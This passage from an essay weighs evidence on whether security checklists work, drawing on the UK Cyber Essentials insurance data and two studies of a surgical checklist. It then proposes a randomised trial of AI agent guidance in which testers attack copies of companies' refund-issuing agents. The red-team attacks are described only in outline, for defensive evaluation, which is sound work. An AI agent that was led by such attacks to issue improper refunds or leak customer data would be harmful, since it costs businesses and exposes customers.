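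In this invented example, even perfect sorting would produce a gap of just 90%, so only a very large difference between companies could explain the whole 92%. The scheme therefore probably has some effect, especially since the 2015 test gives good reason to expect one. The insurance data can't show whether the effect accounts for most of the gap or a small part of it.

Other differences between the groups could push the figure either way. Large companies are more likely to be certified and may also attract more attacks, which would make the scheme look worse than it is. But many small British companies get free cyber insurance with the certificate. If the comparison includes those policies, some holders may have forgotten they were insured and never claimed, which would make the scheme look better than it is. An insurer could address much of this by comparing companies of the same size and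 industry with the same kind of policy, and by publishing the number of claims in each group. A 92% reduction matters far more to a company with a 5% yearly risk than to one with a 0.1% risk.

Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents involving suppliers. The same problem arises here, since a company that asks for certificates probably chooses its suppliers more carefully in other ways.

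Even an effective scheme helps only those who use it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. That is about 0.6%. DSIT's later survey puts the figure at 5% of businesses, but it relies on self-reporting and excludes sole traders.

More large businesses now require the certificate from suppliers, each starting on a particular date. This lets researchers study the scheme without relying on volunteers. They could compare the suppliers' insurance claims before and after that date with the claims of similar suppliers whose customers had no such rule. Suppliers who got certified because they had to are less likely than volunteers to have been unusually careful already.

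### Two studies of a surgical checklist

Medicine has a longer history of testing whether checklists help, and studies of its best-known checklist have given conflicting results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues introduced it at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed about 3,700 patients before the change and 4,000 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

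Hospitals across Ontario later adopted surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number after it. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The sample was large enough to rule out a reduction close to the halving found in the first study.

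The most likely explanation is that the hospitals adopted the checklist differently. Haynes and colleagues worked with a local team at each of the eight hospitals, which trained the staff, and observers recorded whether the staff carried out six safety measures. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. Those reports can't show whether staff used the checklist properly, because a nurse can tick a box without anyone in the room stopping to listen.

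Adoption may not fully explain the results. Neither study had a comparison group, so deaths at the eight hospitals could have fallen for other reasons, including the presence of observers. The fall was also only about two dozen deaths. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement, and their surgeons may already have been following much of the list.

Both possibilities apply to AI guidance. If a government required every company with an agent to complete a checklist, it might soon report 98% compliance and no change in losses. The retailer's bookkeeper could sign the Monday report without comparing any refunds with the returned goods. And a bank that already limits every payment would gain little from a checklist requiring such limits. A study that measured only checklist completion would miss both problems.

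Companies that want the better result could copy the way the eight hospitals adopted the checklist, by letting the staff who handle refunds adapt the list, training them to use it, and having someone watch what happens on a busy day. That takes more time than sending out a document, and a publisher of free guidance can't do it for thousands of companies.

### A trial for AI guidance

No published study appears to have followed companies that adopted AI security guidance and compared their losses with those of similar companies that didn't. The experiments on coding assistants come closest, but they measured the code, not what happened to businesses that used it. OWASP's incident counts can't provide this comparison because the records don't show which guidance the victims had followed.

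A randomised trial could test whether guidance helps for one kind of system. Suppose an insurer or a government recruits 450 medium-sized companies whose AI agents answer customers and can issue refunds or change orders. It randomly assigns the companies to three groups of 150. The first group gets a one-page checklist by email. The second gets the same checklist and two days with a specialist, who helps adapt it to the company's agent. The third carries on as before and gets the checklist after the trial. Random assignment should spread careful companies evenly among the groups.

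Comparing the first two groups would show whether the text alone helps. The third group would show how much the specialist adds, which the two surgical studies could only suggest. All the companies could keep reading free guidance from OWASP and others, since it would be hard to justify forbidding anyone to protect themselves. The trial would therefore measure the checklist's effect beyond that of the guidance already available.

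After six months, testers would attack a copy of each company's agent, connected to test accounts with no real money. They wouldn't know which group the company was in. They would write the attacks after the checklist was final and include some that it didn't mention. Otherwise a checklist could do well in the trial just by teaching companies to pass one particular test. The main result would be the share of companies from which the testers could take more than £500 in a day or obtain another customer's data.

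A trial that uses simulated attacks needs far fewer companies than one that waits for real losses. Suppose the testers would succeed against 40% of companies without the checklist and 25% of companies with it. A trial with about 150 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If researchers instead counted real incidents, and the checklist cut them from 4% of companies a year to 2%, they would need about 1,140 companies in each group. They would also miss every incident that a company failed to notice or chose not to report.

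Real criminals may not behave like the testers, so the researchers should also collect insurance claims and refund records for a year or two, even if 450 companies are too few to give a clear answer about real losses. If the simulated and real results pointed in opposite directions, that would be a reason to distrust the simulation.

The researchers should separately check whether each company had installed the controls by sending the equivalent of a £50.01 refund to its payment system. If most companies in the second group reported having a limit but failed this test, the problem would be adoption. If they passed and the attackers still succeeded as often as in the first group, the checklist would have the wrong controls. Publishers would need to know which problem they had, because clearer wording might help companies install the controls but wouldn't fix a poor choice of controls.

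The main analysis should count every company in its original group, including those that never opened the email. Comparing only the companies that followed the checklist with the rest would repeat the flaw in the insurance data, because those companies would again be the careful ones. The researchers should also publish their plan and main measure before they start, so that they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards.

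The trial has to measure the checklist's drawbacks as well as losses, because a company could achieve a perfect score by switching off its agent or making employees approve everything. The researchers should record staff time, delays for honest customers, and wrongly refused refunds. A checklist that prevented £2,000 of expected losses a year but took £12,000 of staff time would leave the retailer worse off, even if it made the agent safer.

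If testing took three days per company at £600 a day, it would cost £810,000. The specialists' two days with each company in the third group would add £180,000, for a total of just under £1 million before administration. A large insurer could probably recover that if the results helped it set premiums.

The answer would apply to one checklist and one kind of agent, and a new model could change which attacks work. The researchers could get a longer-lasting result by recording which control stopped each attack, since a finding about limits in the payment system would probably still hold for a new model.
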